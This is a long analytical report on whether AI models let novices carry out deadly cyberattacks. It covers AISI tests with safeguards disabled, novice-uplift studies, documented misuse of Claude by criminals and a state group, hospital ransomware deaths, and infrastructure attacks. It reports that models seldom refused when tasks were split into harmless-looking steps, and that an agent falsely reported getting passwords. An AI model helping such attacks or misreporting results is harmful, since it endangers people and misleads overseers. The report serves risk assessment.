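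This does not show that a novice can now break into a well-protected company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which a member of the public could not easily do. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team responding to intrusions, and one important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first having to work their way to them, though they still had no passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's researchers describing this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise".

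According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The simulated network may, after all, have been better protected than many real ones.

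AISI did not measure how much these models would help a human attacker. But if a model needs only a goal, its user's skill adds little, at least until something goes wrong. Someone without access to the best models may not have to wait long for comparable ones, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

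### Why the studies disagree

Two other studies do put people back into the picture, and at first sight they contradict each other about who benefits.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested code that mid-2025 AI models wrote for eight tasks a low-skilled attacker might try. They broke each task into small steps that look harmless on their own. The ten models rarely refused these steps, even when they recognised the safety problem in a separate test, and most produced functionally complete code. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those who had the code got 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The group with the code did better on seven of the eight tasks.

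A second analysis, which compared the effects task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen novice with the code would outperform one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not significant, probably because eight tasks are too few.

Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean if Che and colleagues ranked people by how they did without the code, because anyone who was merely unlucky on those tasks would tend to do better on others even if the code were useless.

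In the second study, Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 competition teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, over three days and 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI-assisted teams as a whole completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time, but elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many. Lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, and often got stuck in loops. Hack The Box blamed too little oversight and too little familiarity with the tools.

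AI also helped weaker teams, sometimes enabling them to solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, while experts gained mainly speed. Across all active participants, the solve rate with AI was 3.2 times the rate without it. Among the best 5% of teams it was 1.7 times as high, at 27% with AI and 16% without. These comparisons are less reliable because teams chose whether to use AI and were ranked by their results. A weak team with a good agent may have risen to the middle of the rankings, leaving teams whose agents failed below it. Even the weakest entrants had signed up for a hacking competition, so few of them can have been novices in the sense used here.

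The studies disagree partly because RAND's main result concerned whole chains, while Che and colleagues counted steps. The same help can look very different on the two measures. If novices have a 60% chance of getting past each step in a ten-step chain, they complete 1.5 steps on average, and 0.6% finish the chain. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the average rises to 2.3 steps, close to the gain that Che and colleagues found, but still only 2.8% finish. With 40 people in each group, that would mean about one finisher with AI and probably none without. A trial of that size would have roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting the extra steps and almost no chance of detecting the extra finishers, even though only finishers would harm a victim.

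The studies also differ in how much work they left to the person. Che and colleagues gave novices working code, RAND's participants had to talk to a chatbot, and the competing teams supervised agents on problems that the agents often could not solve. Expertise is most valuable when an agent gets stuck, because an expert can see that it is pursuing the wrong idea and redirect it. If the agent never gets stuck, as in RAND's retest, the expert and the novice get the same result. Whether AI favours novices or experts therefore depends on how hard the target is for the agent, which can change within months. GPT-5.6 Sol could not finish Zero Energy, so a person using it would have needed to supply the missing skill, which was not necessary with GPT-6 Astra.

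### What low-skill criminals have done with AI

Testing what novices could do with AI doesn't show whether they do it. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued that a risk assessment must also consider how attackers adopt AI and how much damage they could do with it. The models they tested gave only moderately accurate help. We can no longer safely assume that models are so limited, but evidence about adoption and potential damage is still needed.

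The clearest cases come from the AI companies, which can read what their users ask for. In August 2025 Anthropic reported on a criminal who had used Claude to develop ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. He sold versions of it online to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that he could not have written or repaired the essential parts, such as the encryption, without the model. Claude gave real help to someone with little skill, though he did not break into anything himself.

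The same report described someone who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic called the attacker sophisticated, so the case suggests that one skilled person can now do the work of a team. It is weaker evidence that AI lets amateurs hack, though people often cite it as proof of that.

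That November, Anthropic disclosed a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group aimed Claude Code at about 30 organisations and left it to do 80–90% of the work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Professionals would notice such errors quickly, but a novice might not know how to check for them. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

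OpenAI's misuse reports from 2025 are less alarming. The company mostly saw attackers adding AI to methods they already used to work faster, rather than gaining new abilities. Both companies can report only what they catch on their own services, so their reports leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model at home. They also have to infer a user's skill from the conversations.

These reports also predate the agents that did so well in 2026. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The increase could mean that novices have become hackers, but it could also mean that existing attackers have become more active or that victims have become better at recognising AI.

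The ransomware seller and the data thief in Anthropic's August report both wanted money. The thief threatened to publish the victims' data rather than lock them out of their computers. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, but says it is unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

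## How many people have cyberattacks killed?

No cyberattack is known to have killed dozens of people in a single event. Cyberattacks have very probably killed people, mostly patients in hospitals that criminals attacked for money, but those patients' deaths appear only in statistics. The best estimate is several dozen deaths over six years among Americans on Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people.

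### Deaths in attacked hospitals

When ransomware locks a hospital's computers, staff lose access to patient records, scans and monitors and have to work on paper, which slows treatment.

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to Medicare claims. They concentrated on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because a hospital under attack turns ambulances away, which may make its new patients healthier or sicker than usual.

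Patients in bed on any given day are more likely to die than patients who left in the previous five weeks, because the sickest tend to stay longest. The researchers therefore measured this gap in death rates at attacked hospitals and subtracted the gap at similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state:

Effect of attack = gap at attacked hospitals − gap at unattacked hospitals

The gap was about 4.0 percentage points at attacked hospitals and 2.8 at the others, a difference of 1.2 points. Neprash and colleagues found a difference of 1.27 points after allowing for patients' age, illnesses and treatment, and 1.40 points when they used a different comparison group, hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. Either way, an attack caused roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients who were in hospital when it began.

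That is a 34–38% increase over the usual death rate, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Hospitals also treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. A separate study of California hospitals also found temporary falls in emergency visits and admissions (reported in Gotkine, *Drop in ED visits, admissions seen in hospitals targeted by ransomware*, 2024).

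The team's earlier working paper, *Hacked to Pieces?* by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, gave lower estimates of the effect on deaths:

| | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked hospitals | 163 | 148 |
| Fall in patient volume, first week | 17–25% | 17–24% |
| Rise in death rate, compared with unattacked hospitals | 0.77 points (21%) | 1.27 points (34%) |
| Rise in death rate, compared with hospitals attacked later | 1.2 points (36%) | 1.40 points (38%) |

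The working paper's estimate of 0.77 points was not quite statistically significant, but the published estimate of 1.27 points clearly is. The estimate probably changed partly because the published version uses a matched group of unattacked hospitals for comparison, while the working paper used all unattacked hospitals elsewhere in the state.

Many articles, including one by SecureWorld (2024), say that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. According to the email-security company Paubox, this estimate comes from an earlier version of the analysis. It fits the working paper's figures. If about 5,500 patients were in hospital when the attacks began, an extra 0.77% of them dying would mean 42 deaths, and an extra 1.2% would mean 66. The published rates would give about 70 to 77 deaths among the same number of patients. But the margin of error is wide, and on the 1.27-point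 estimate the toll could be about 20 to 120.

The true number of deaths is probably higher, because the data exclude most people under 65 and everyone on Medicare's privately run plans. But the working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, a measure that should also include deaths in hospital. Some victims may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway, or the effect may be too small to detect in the broader measure.

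Deaths at neighbouring hospitals could also be missing from the count. These hospitals take in most of the patients whom an attacked hospital turns away. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already there, but a small rise would be hard to detect and could still mean many deaths because so many patients are involved. AlgeriaTech's *The Line Has Been Crossed* describes a study of hospitals near one in San Diego that criminals attacked in May 2021. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, survival without serious brain damage fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. These figures come from a single incident and probably very few patients, since one survivor out of 22 would give 4.5%.

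An older finding suggests that the response to an attack can also do harm. Krebs on Security (2019) reported on Vanderbilt University research that found up to 36 additional deaths per 10,000 heart attacks each year at hospitals that had suffered a data breach. Suspected heart-attack patients at these hospitals waited 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, a delay the researchers linked to efforts to fix the breach. Their data also included breaches such as misplaced laptops, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of deliberate attacks.

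None of this amounts to a mass-casualty event. The 5,500 patients were spread over 74 attacks, so the average attack killed about one Medicare patient or fewer. The largest attack in the working paper hit 22 hospitals and, at the published rates, would have killed about ten Medicare patients. An attack on 60 such hospitals at once might kill more than two dozen. Ransomware could therefore cause a mass-casualty event by hitting enough hospitals, even if the attackers never tampered with a pump or a breaker.

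### Deaths linked to a particular attack

Investigators have rarely linked a named attack to a particular death. In September 2020, ransomware disrupted the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to a more distant hospital, where she died. German authorities investigated a possible negligent homicide, but police concluded that they could not establish that the attack caused her death, according to TechTarget's *Studies show ransomware has already caused patient deaths*. The attackers had apparently meant to hit the university rather than its hospital, and handed over the key to unlock the files when police told them of the mistake.

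The evidence that a cyberattack contributed to a death is stronger in the case of Nicko Silar, who was born in Alabama in July 2019 during an attack on the hospital. Staff could not see the fetal heart monitors on the usual screens, and nobody noticed that the umbilical cord was around her neck. She suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. The doctor texted that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the readout, and that "this was preventable." The hospital denied responsibility and settled the mother's lawsuit for an undisclosed sum, SecureWorld reports, so no court ruled on what caused the death.

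Of the three cases, the one in London is the most firmly attributed to a cyberattack, and the hospital trust itself made the link. On 3 June 2024 the Qilin gang attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result that it attributed to the attack, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS*. Health officials also confirmed that the attack had harmed 170 patients, The Independent reported.

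Hospitals have little reason to look for links between cyberattacks and deaths, since finding one may expose them to a lawsuit. After the WannaCry outbreak disrupted much of Britain's health service in 2017, the security specialist Joshua Corman told TechTarget "it's impossible people didn't die". *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Saira Ghafur and colleagues, 2019) found no difference in deaths in emergency departments. That does not rule out a few deaths elsewhere, but it makes a large hidden toll unlikely.

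No death in 2026 appears to have been publicly tied to a particular attack yet. This is only weakly reassuring, because the London death became public about a year after the attack. In October 2026 an incident at the University of New Mexico's health system forced it to divert ambulances and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients and Close Clinics* (2026). If patients died as a result, showing it could take years of claims data.

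Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Congress in 2026 that hospital ransomware had killed at least 47 people by 2021 and that the number was "almost certainly in the hundreds today". TechRadar's *'Felony murder law does not require that a defendant pull the trigger'* reports that she also said attacks had risen from 238 in 2024 to 460 in 2025. The 47 deaths occurred over a period with 374 recorded attacks on American healthcare providers, or about one death for every eight attacks. At that rate, the 698 attacks in 2024 and 2025 would have killed nearly 90 more people. A total in the low hundreds is therefore plausible, but this is an extrapolation, and the two sets of attacks may not have been counted in the same way.

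### Attacks on machinery

All of these deaths came from lost services. Attacks that reached physical equipment, including those on water systems since 2023, are not publicly known to have killed anyone. States carried out the best-known of these attacks.

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of them. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built Stuxnet, though neither has admitted this. The security company Symantec traced its development back to as early as 2005, so the operation took years. Stuxnet's makers wanted the failures to look like bad luck, and an explosion would have revealed the sabotage. Each centrifuge also holds only a little gas at low pressure, so breaking one is unlikely to kill anybody.

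On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The United States later charged officers of Russian military intelligence, whose hacking unit is known as Sandworm. The attackers spent at least six months inside the companies' networks before they opened the breakers remotely. They also erased computers and disabled communications equipment to slow the repairs. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Most people can get through a few hours without electricity, and hospitals have generators.

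A year later, after months of preparation, Sandworm attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv. Its malware opened the breakers automatically and cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity, but engineers restored it in just over an hour. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had wanted to do more lasting damage. They also tried to disable devices that protect grid equipment, so that the equipment might be damaged when engineers switched the power back on, but this failed because of programming mistakes in the malware.

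The Triton attack came closest to killing workers directly. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached its safety system, the separate set of controllers that shuts the plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. They had reportedly been in the company's network since 2014. Their malware could have disabled the safety system, and another fault or a second attack might then have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. Instead, the controllers detected an error and shut the plant down. The owner lost production, but there was no known physical damage. The United States blamed a Russian government research institute and charged one of its employees.

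Safety equipment and repair crews did much to prevent worse damage in both Kyiv and Saudi Arabia, but the attackers' own mistakes also helped. An AI model that writes more reliable code could make some such mistakes less likely.

### The sceptics' case

Some scholars think we should expect a low death toll. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war has to be potentially lethal, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. He knew of no cyberattack that met all three conditions, and he pointed out that code contains no explosive. He classed politically motivated attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all much older than computers.

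In September 2024, Israel killed dozens of people in Lebanon by setting off thousands of pagers and radios with remote signals. The signals were digital, but they were deadly only because Israeli agents had hidden explosives in the devices beforehand.

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke focused more on what an attacker gains. He argued that victims can usually repair the damage, so a cyberattack rarely changes the balance of power unless an army exploits the disruption. An attacker also finds it hard to make threats, because revealing a method lets the victim block it. Gartzke concluded that cyberattacks would mostly benefit states that were already strong.

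Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyberattacks are limited because hackers want speed, intense effects and control, but improving one tends to worsen the others. Attackers who want to do severe damage have to study the target for longer, and hurrying makes them more likely to make mistakes or be discovered. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, spread quickly, but its makers lost control of it and it hit companies around the world, some of them Russian.

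Much of this reasoning concerns governments that want to win something. A person who only wants to kill does not need to make credible threats or hold territory, and repairing a power grid does not undo the deaths caused by an outage. Such a person might also not care who else gets hurt, so losing control of an attack, as NotPetya's makers did, would matter less. Maschmeyer's trilemma still applies inside a plant, where an attacker who does not control the process precisely will probably only shut the plant down. AI could ease the trilemma by doing months of study in days, if the necessary information is available.

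### Hard to do, or seldom tried?

A low death toll could mean that killing many people by hacking is hard, or that the people able to do it have not wanted to. The second explanation accounts for much of the low toll. Ransomware gangs want to be paid, and TechRadar notes that some have avoided hospitals because such attacks attract the police. In June 2022 a group called Predatory Sparrow, widely suspected of links to Israel, claimed an attack on an Iranian steelworks. Its video appeared to show workers leaving before molten metal spilled across the floor, and the group said it had taken care to protect innocent people. If the video is genuine, the attackers could have killed workers but chose not to.

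Groups that wanted to kill have mostly lacked the skill to do it through cyberattacks. Supporters of Islamic State used hacking mainly for propaganda and publishing lists of people they wanted others to murder. Thousands of harmless intrusions are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone had both the intent and the skill.

Suppose that only the 2016 attack near Kyiv and Triton count as serious attempts to cause dangerous physical damage. Even Triton may not count, since outsiders don't know whether its attackers meant to cause an explosion. If both attempts failed and each had the same chance of success, that chance could be as high as 78% and still be consistent with the record at the usual 95% confidence level, because (1 − 0.78)² is about 0.05. Two failures are therefore far too few to show that such attacks cannot work.

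Russia's war against Ukraine is better evidence that deadly cyberattacks are difficult. Russia has killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians since February 2022, so reluctance to kill is a poor explanation for its hackers' failure to cause mass casualties. Russia's Sandworm hacking unit tried to cut Ukraine's power again in April 2022, but defenders stopped it. According to the security company Mandiant, it succeeded that October, on a day when Russian missiles were also hitting the grid. The missiles did far more damage. Sandworm is one of the most experienced hacking units in the world, yet its wartime attacks have added little to the damage done by bombardment.

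## Could a novice with AI cause mass deaths through water, power or industrial systems?

To cause mass deaths, a novice with AI would have to kill more people than Sandworm, whose officers know how to get from an office computer to a circuit breaker but have killed few people that way, if any. AI can now do much of the work of breaking in and finding the control equipment, at least where defences are weak. It helps less with working out which command would be dangerous, and hardly at all with getting past the valves, reserves and people that usually stop such a command from killing anybody. A novice is therefore unlikely to kill dozens of people by attacking a single water works or substation. The more worrying possibilities are attacks on many sites at once, a long blackout in extreme weather, a release of toxic gas, and attacks on vehicles.

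### From the office network to the control equipment

Most utilities keep their IT and OT on separate networks, with a few connections between them so that, for example, managers can see how much water a plant is pumping and suppliers can service machines remotely. An intruder who starts with a stolen office password has to find and cross one of these connections.

AISI built its "Cooling Tower" range to test this by simulating a seven-step attack that starts in an office network and ends at industrial equipment. Early models averaged one or two steps. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview did not finish either, but AISI pointed out that it got stuck in the IT part, so the result reveals little about how well it could handle the industrial part. By May 2026, a newer version had completed the whole attack in three of ten runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere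 from about 7% to 65%.

Like "The Last Ones", the simulation starts the attacker inside a small network that AISI describes as undefended. It also has no human operator who might notice that a pump sounds wrong. Finishing the range shows that a model can reach and operate the equipment, but not that anybody would have been hurt.

An attacker has already used AI to look for a way from a water utility's office network into its industrial control systems. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. The security company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to help examine the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts written by AI. The attacker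 used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data.

The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and asked Claude to survey the utility's office network. Although nobody had told it anything about industrial systems, Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the control systems and picked it out as a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control equipment any other way.

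This would help a novice who has never heard of OT and so would not know to look for it. Claude found it within hours of getting into the office network. But nobody knows who the attacker was, and anyone who can break into several government organisations may be quite skilled. Guessing passwords is also about the simplest kind of attack, and a single password stopped it.

Dragos found no new technique for attacking industrial equipment in the files. It thinks some public discussion has exaggerated what attackers can do to infrastructure with autonomous AI. Since Dragos sells security for industrial networks, it has no commercial reason to play the threat down. But its conclusion rests on attacks that used last winter's models, and newer ones may not need to guess passwords. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its safeguards, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real phone operating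 systems and databases, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model still had clear limitations against well-protected targets.

### Controllers that anyone can reach

Some utilities connect their controllers directly to the internet, often so that a technician can check a remote pump from home. An attacker who finds one can reach it without going through the office network. Most of the best-known attacks on water systems since 2023 happened this way.

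| Date and place | Attacker | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Aliquippa, Pennsylvania | CyberAv3ngers, which the US links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Staff ran a pressure station by hand |
| December 2023, County Mayo, Ireland | Attackers with an anti-Israel message | About 180 households had no water for two days |
| January 2024, Muleshoe, Texas | Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a pro-Russian group | A water tank overflowed for 30–45 minutes |
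| April 2025, Bremanger, Norway | Pro-Russian hackers, according to Norway's security service | A dam released extra water for four hours |
| July 2026, Minnesota and other states | Unconfirmed; US officials suspect Iran | Dozens of utilities lost automatic controls |

None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone. In 2024 American agencies described the methods of pro-Russian "hacktivists" as mostly unsophisticated and their effects as a nuisance. People with modest skills could therefore already reach the controls of a small water system before AI was much help to them. Murray and colleagues left hobby hackers out of their infrastructure models as unrealistic, which seems too strict for the smallest and worst-protected systems. Unlike a novice, however, the hacktivists had some practice and a group behind them.

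The Minnesota attack was by far the largest. TechRadar reported that it hit the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems over two days in late July, four days after the American cybersecurity agency CISA had warned of attacks on internet-exposed controllers. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, according to the security company Avertium, and operators lost control of their equipment.

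An operator in the town of Braham found that the water treatment plant's pump was not working (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Residents did not lose water because the town's tower usually holds enough for two days. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the larger city of Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations and ran them by hand.

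At least seven states reported incidents, and some utilities elsewhere told customers to boil their water, according to SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems*. Utilities do this when pressure in the pipes drops, because dirty water can then get sucked into them. SecureWorld calls Minnesota's margin of safety narrow because it depended on full water towers and quick operators. Utilities still said water quality and public health had not suffered, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*.

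The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American intelligence officials thought Iran was probably responsible for the attack, though their agencies had not reached a definite conclusion, and that President Trump blamed Minnesota's government instead. If Iran was responsible, the attack is little direct evidence of what novices can do. But changing a password on an exposed controller is not difficult, so a novice with an AI agent might well be able to do it.

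Thirty attacks that hurt nobody are also weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. If each had a 10% chance of hurting somebody, there would still be about a 4% chance that all 30 hurt nobody. Changing passwords is a way to lock operators out, so these attackers were probably not trying to poison anybody.

Three weeks later, American agencies warned about attackers who do use AI. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) concerns a family of controllers that run equipment in factories, power stations, water works and chemical plants. The attackers search for controllers exposed to the internet and have AI write programs to attack them, using public information about known flaws. The programs look like ordinary monitoring software but can read and change a controller's memory. The agencies say AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise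 and time this takes.

The agencies do not say who the attackers are or how much they knew before they used AI. They think the attackers are mainly studying how particular sites are set up and preparing to disrupt them later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* notes that the activity had not included confirmed destructive attacks. The activity is still worrying because attackers learn which commands would be dangerous at a site by studying it.

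### Why controlling a PLC is not enough

Working out which command would be dangerous can be hard. The dose of a chemical may appear only as a number in the controller's memory, and the drawings that explain it may exist only on paper. If the drawings are on the office network, AI makes this much easier because a model can read them along with the manuals. Otherwise, the model has to infer how the plant works from readings that change as it runs. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when it had to make time-sensitive decisions, which would be a serious weakness if an attacker relied on it to push a chemical process out of control. Newer models may be better at this.

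Even people who know a system well have found it hard to do much harm. In 2000 Vitek Boden took over the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, by radio. He had worked for the company that installed them, and the council had refused him a job. Over dozens of attempts, he spilled about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers. The sewage killed fish and other wildlife, but no people.

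The equipment also limits what an attacker can do. A dosing pump has a maximum speed, its tank holds a limited amount, and the water dilutes whatever the pump adds. A 1988 accident in Cornwall shows how much these limits can reduce harm. A lorry driver emptied 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank at a treatment works near Camelford, and the water went to about 20,000 people. Many had rashes, mouth ulcers or stomach trouble, and the water authority did not tell them what had happened for more than two weeks. There was no wave of deaths, although people still disagree about the long-term effects. If 20 tonnes of the wrong chemical did not kill dozens of people, it is hard to see how changing a pump's settings usually would.

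Operators can also undo a dangerous command. In February 2021, an operator at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 parts per million to 11,100 and immediately put it back. Officials said the water would have taken at least a day to reach anyone and that sensors would have raised the alarm first. The FBI later could not confirm that anyone had hacked the plant, and a former city manager said an employee had probably made a mistake.

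Water testing is less reliable when nobody knows what to look for. In 1993 a parasite called cryptosporidium got through a treatment works in Milwaukee. About 400,000 people fell ill and more than 50 died, most of whom had AIDS. Officials realised there was a problem only after many people were sick. This is the best evidence that a failure at a water works can cause mass casualties. But the parasite was already in the lake that supplied the city, and a hacker who weakened the treatment would need the luck of having something that dangerous in the water at the time.

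Processes that could explode or release toxic gas usually have stronger protection, including mechanical relief valves and a separate safety system like the one Triton's makers attacked. Safety systems are more exposed than the valves because they run software, and the agencies' list of targeted Siemens models includes safety controllers. An attacker might therefore be able to disable one layer of protection, but would still have to create the dangerous condition and get past any remaining layers.

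### Many sites at once, and long blackouts

All these protections work best when only a few plants are affected. Braham needed someone to notice the fault, a backup to restore and a tower with water in it. If attackers did the same to 3,000 towns, some would have no recent backup, some towers would be nearly empty, and there would be too few repair crews. AI makes such an attack more plausible, since an agent can work on thousands of controllers at once.

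Attackers have already targeted energy systems in winter. On one day in December 2025, they hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. They damaged control devices, but electricity and heating stayed on. Polish investigators and security companies linked the attack to Russian state hackers. An attack in January 2024 did cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for nearly two days in freezing weather, but it is not known to have killed anyone.

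The death toll of a blackout depends on how long it lasts, how many people it affects and, above all, the weather. No cyberattack has caused a blackout lasting days, so the best evidence comes from accidents and simulations. G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) estimated that the blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where most people had power back within about a day. Texas's health department counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power for up to several days. Brian Stone and colleagues (2023) simulated a blackout in Phoenix, Arizona, during a heatwave and estimated about 13,000 deaths.

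| Blackout | People affected | Deaths | People per death | People affected for 24 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | 90 | 90,000 | 2.1 million |
| Texas, 2021 | 10 million | 246 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| Phoenix, simulated | 1.6 million | 13,000 | 120 | 3,000 |

The last two columns are rough calculations from the published figures. The Texas deaths include some from road accidents caused by the storm rather than the power cuts. The Phoenix estimate is much higher because the city is extremely hot and nearly everyone depends on air conditioning. It also assumes that the whole city loses power for days and that people mostly stay home as indoor temperatures rise. If many drove away or reached a building with a generator, far fewer would die. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, a blackout there could kill more than a thousand people.

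A novice would find it very hard to cause a blackout that lasts for days, which usually requires damage to large equipment or a grid collapse that engineers struggle to reverse. After hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, crews restored it within hours. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge, describes a scenario in which malware damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million Americans without electricity. It predicts more deaths but does not estimate how many. The attackers in the scenario are a capable team who prepare for months.

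An attacker who happened to strike when a grid was already under strain might not need to break much. The 2003 blackout, which no attacker caused, began when a few power lines touched trees. A software fault had silenced the alarms at a utility in Ohio, so its operators did not realise that their lines were failing, and the blackout spread to some 50 million people. Nobody can easily predict when such an attack would work, and a novice probably could not, but someone who makes many attempts may not need to predict it.

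### Toxic releases and transport

A release of toxic gas could kill far more people than most attacks on water. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate while several of its safety systems were switched off or out of order. The gas killed thousands of people, many within hours. Well-run plants are much safer, but an attacker needs to find only one with similar failures.

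The US Department of Homeland Security published a planning scenario in which terrorists blow up a chlorine tank in a city, killing 17,500 people. That figure assumes a large population is downwind. When a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, released about 60 tons of chlorine in 2005, nine people died, but the crash happened in the middle of the night in a small town. A release in a crowded city could be much worse. A hacker without explosives would have to make the plant's own equipment burst or open a tank, despite the protection described above. A toxic release is therefore probably one of the hardest outcomes for a novice to bring about, though it is also one of the deadliest for which there are published estimates.

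Cars have no control room, no stored reserve and no engineer with 90 minutes to restore a backup. In 2015, researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet and cut its transmission while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog claimed in *Kill Switch* (2019) that a rush-hour attack on a whole fleet of connected cars could kill about 3,000 people. This estimate is rough and assumes that one attack works on a very large number of moving cars at once.

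That assumption is hard to meet. Miller and Valasek were experts who spent a long time on one type of car, and the manufacturer and its mobile network blocked their remote access once they knew about it. AI could shorten the research considerably, but a novice would still need a flaw that works remotely on many cars and affects steering or brakes, and would probably have no fleet to practise on. If someone found such a flaw, drivers would have only seconds to react. Vehicles are perhaps the case where better hacking alone would bring an attacker closest to killing dozens of people.

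The evidence on public transport is more mixed. In 2008 a 14-year-old in Łódź, Poland, adapted a television remote control to switch the points on the city's tram tracks. Four trams derailed and 12 people were hurt. He was good at electronics and had studied the trams for some time, but he had no help from an organisation or AI. Main-line railways are usually harder to attack in this way because their signalling stops trains when something fails.

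A single airliner carries enough people for a crash to cause mass casualties. But manufacturers separate flight controls from passenger internet, and pilots can often switch off a faulty system or ignore it. In January 2025 CISA warned about flaws in the collision-avoidance equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend. Researchers had triggered false warnings in a laboratory, but CISA thought it unlikely that anyone could do so outside one, because the attack requires very specific conditions.

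### SaferAI's model of attacks on the grid

The non-profit SaferAI led the most detailed attempt to quantify the risk of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, a model by Murray and colleagues. For each type of attack, the model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attempt.

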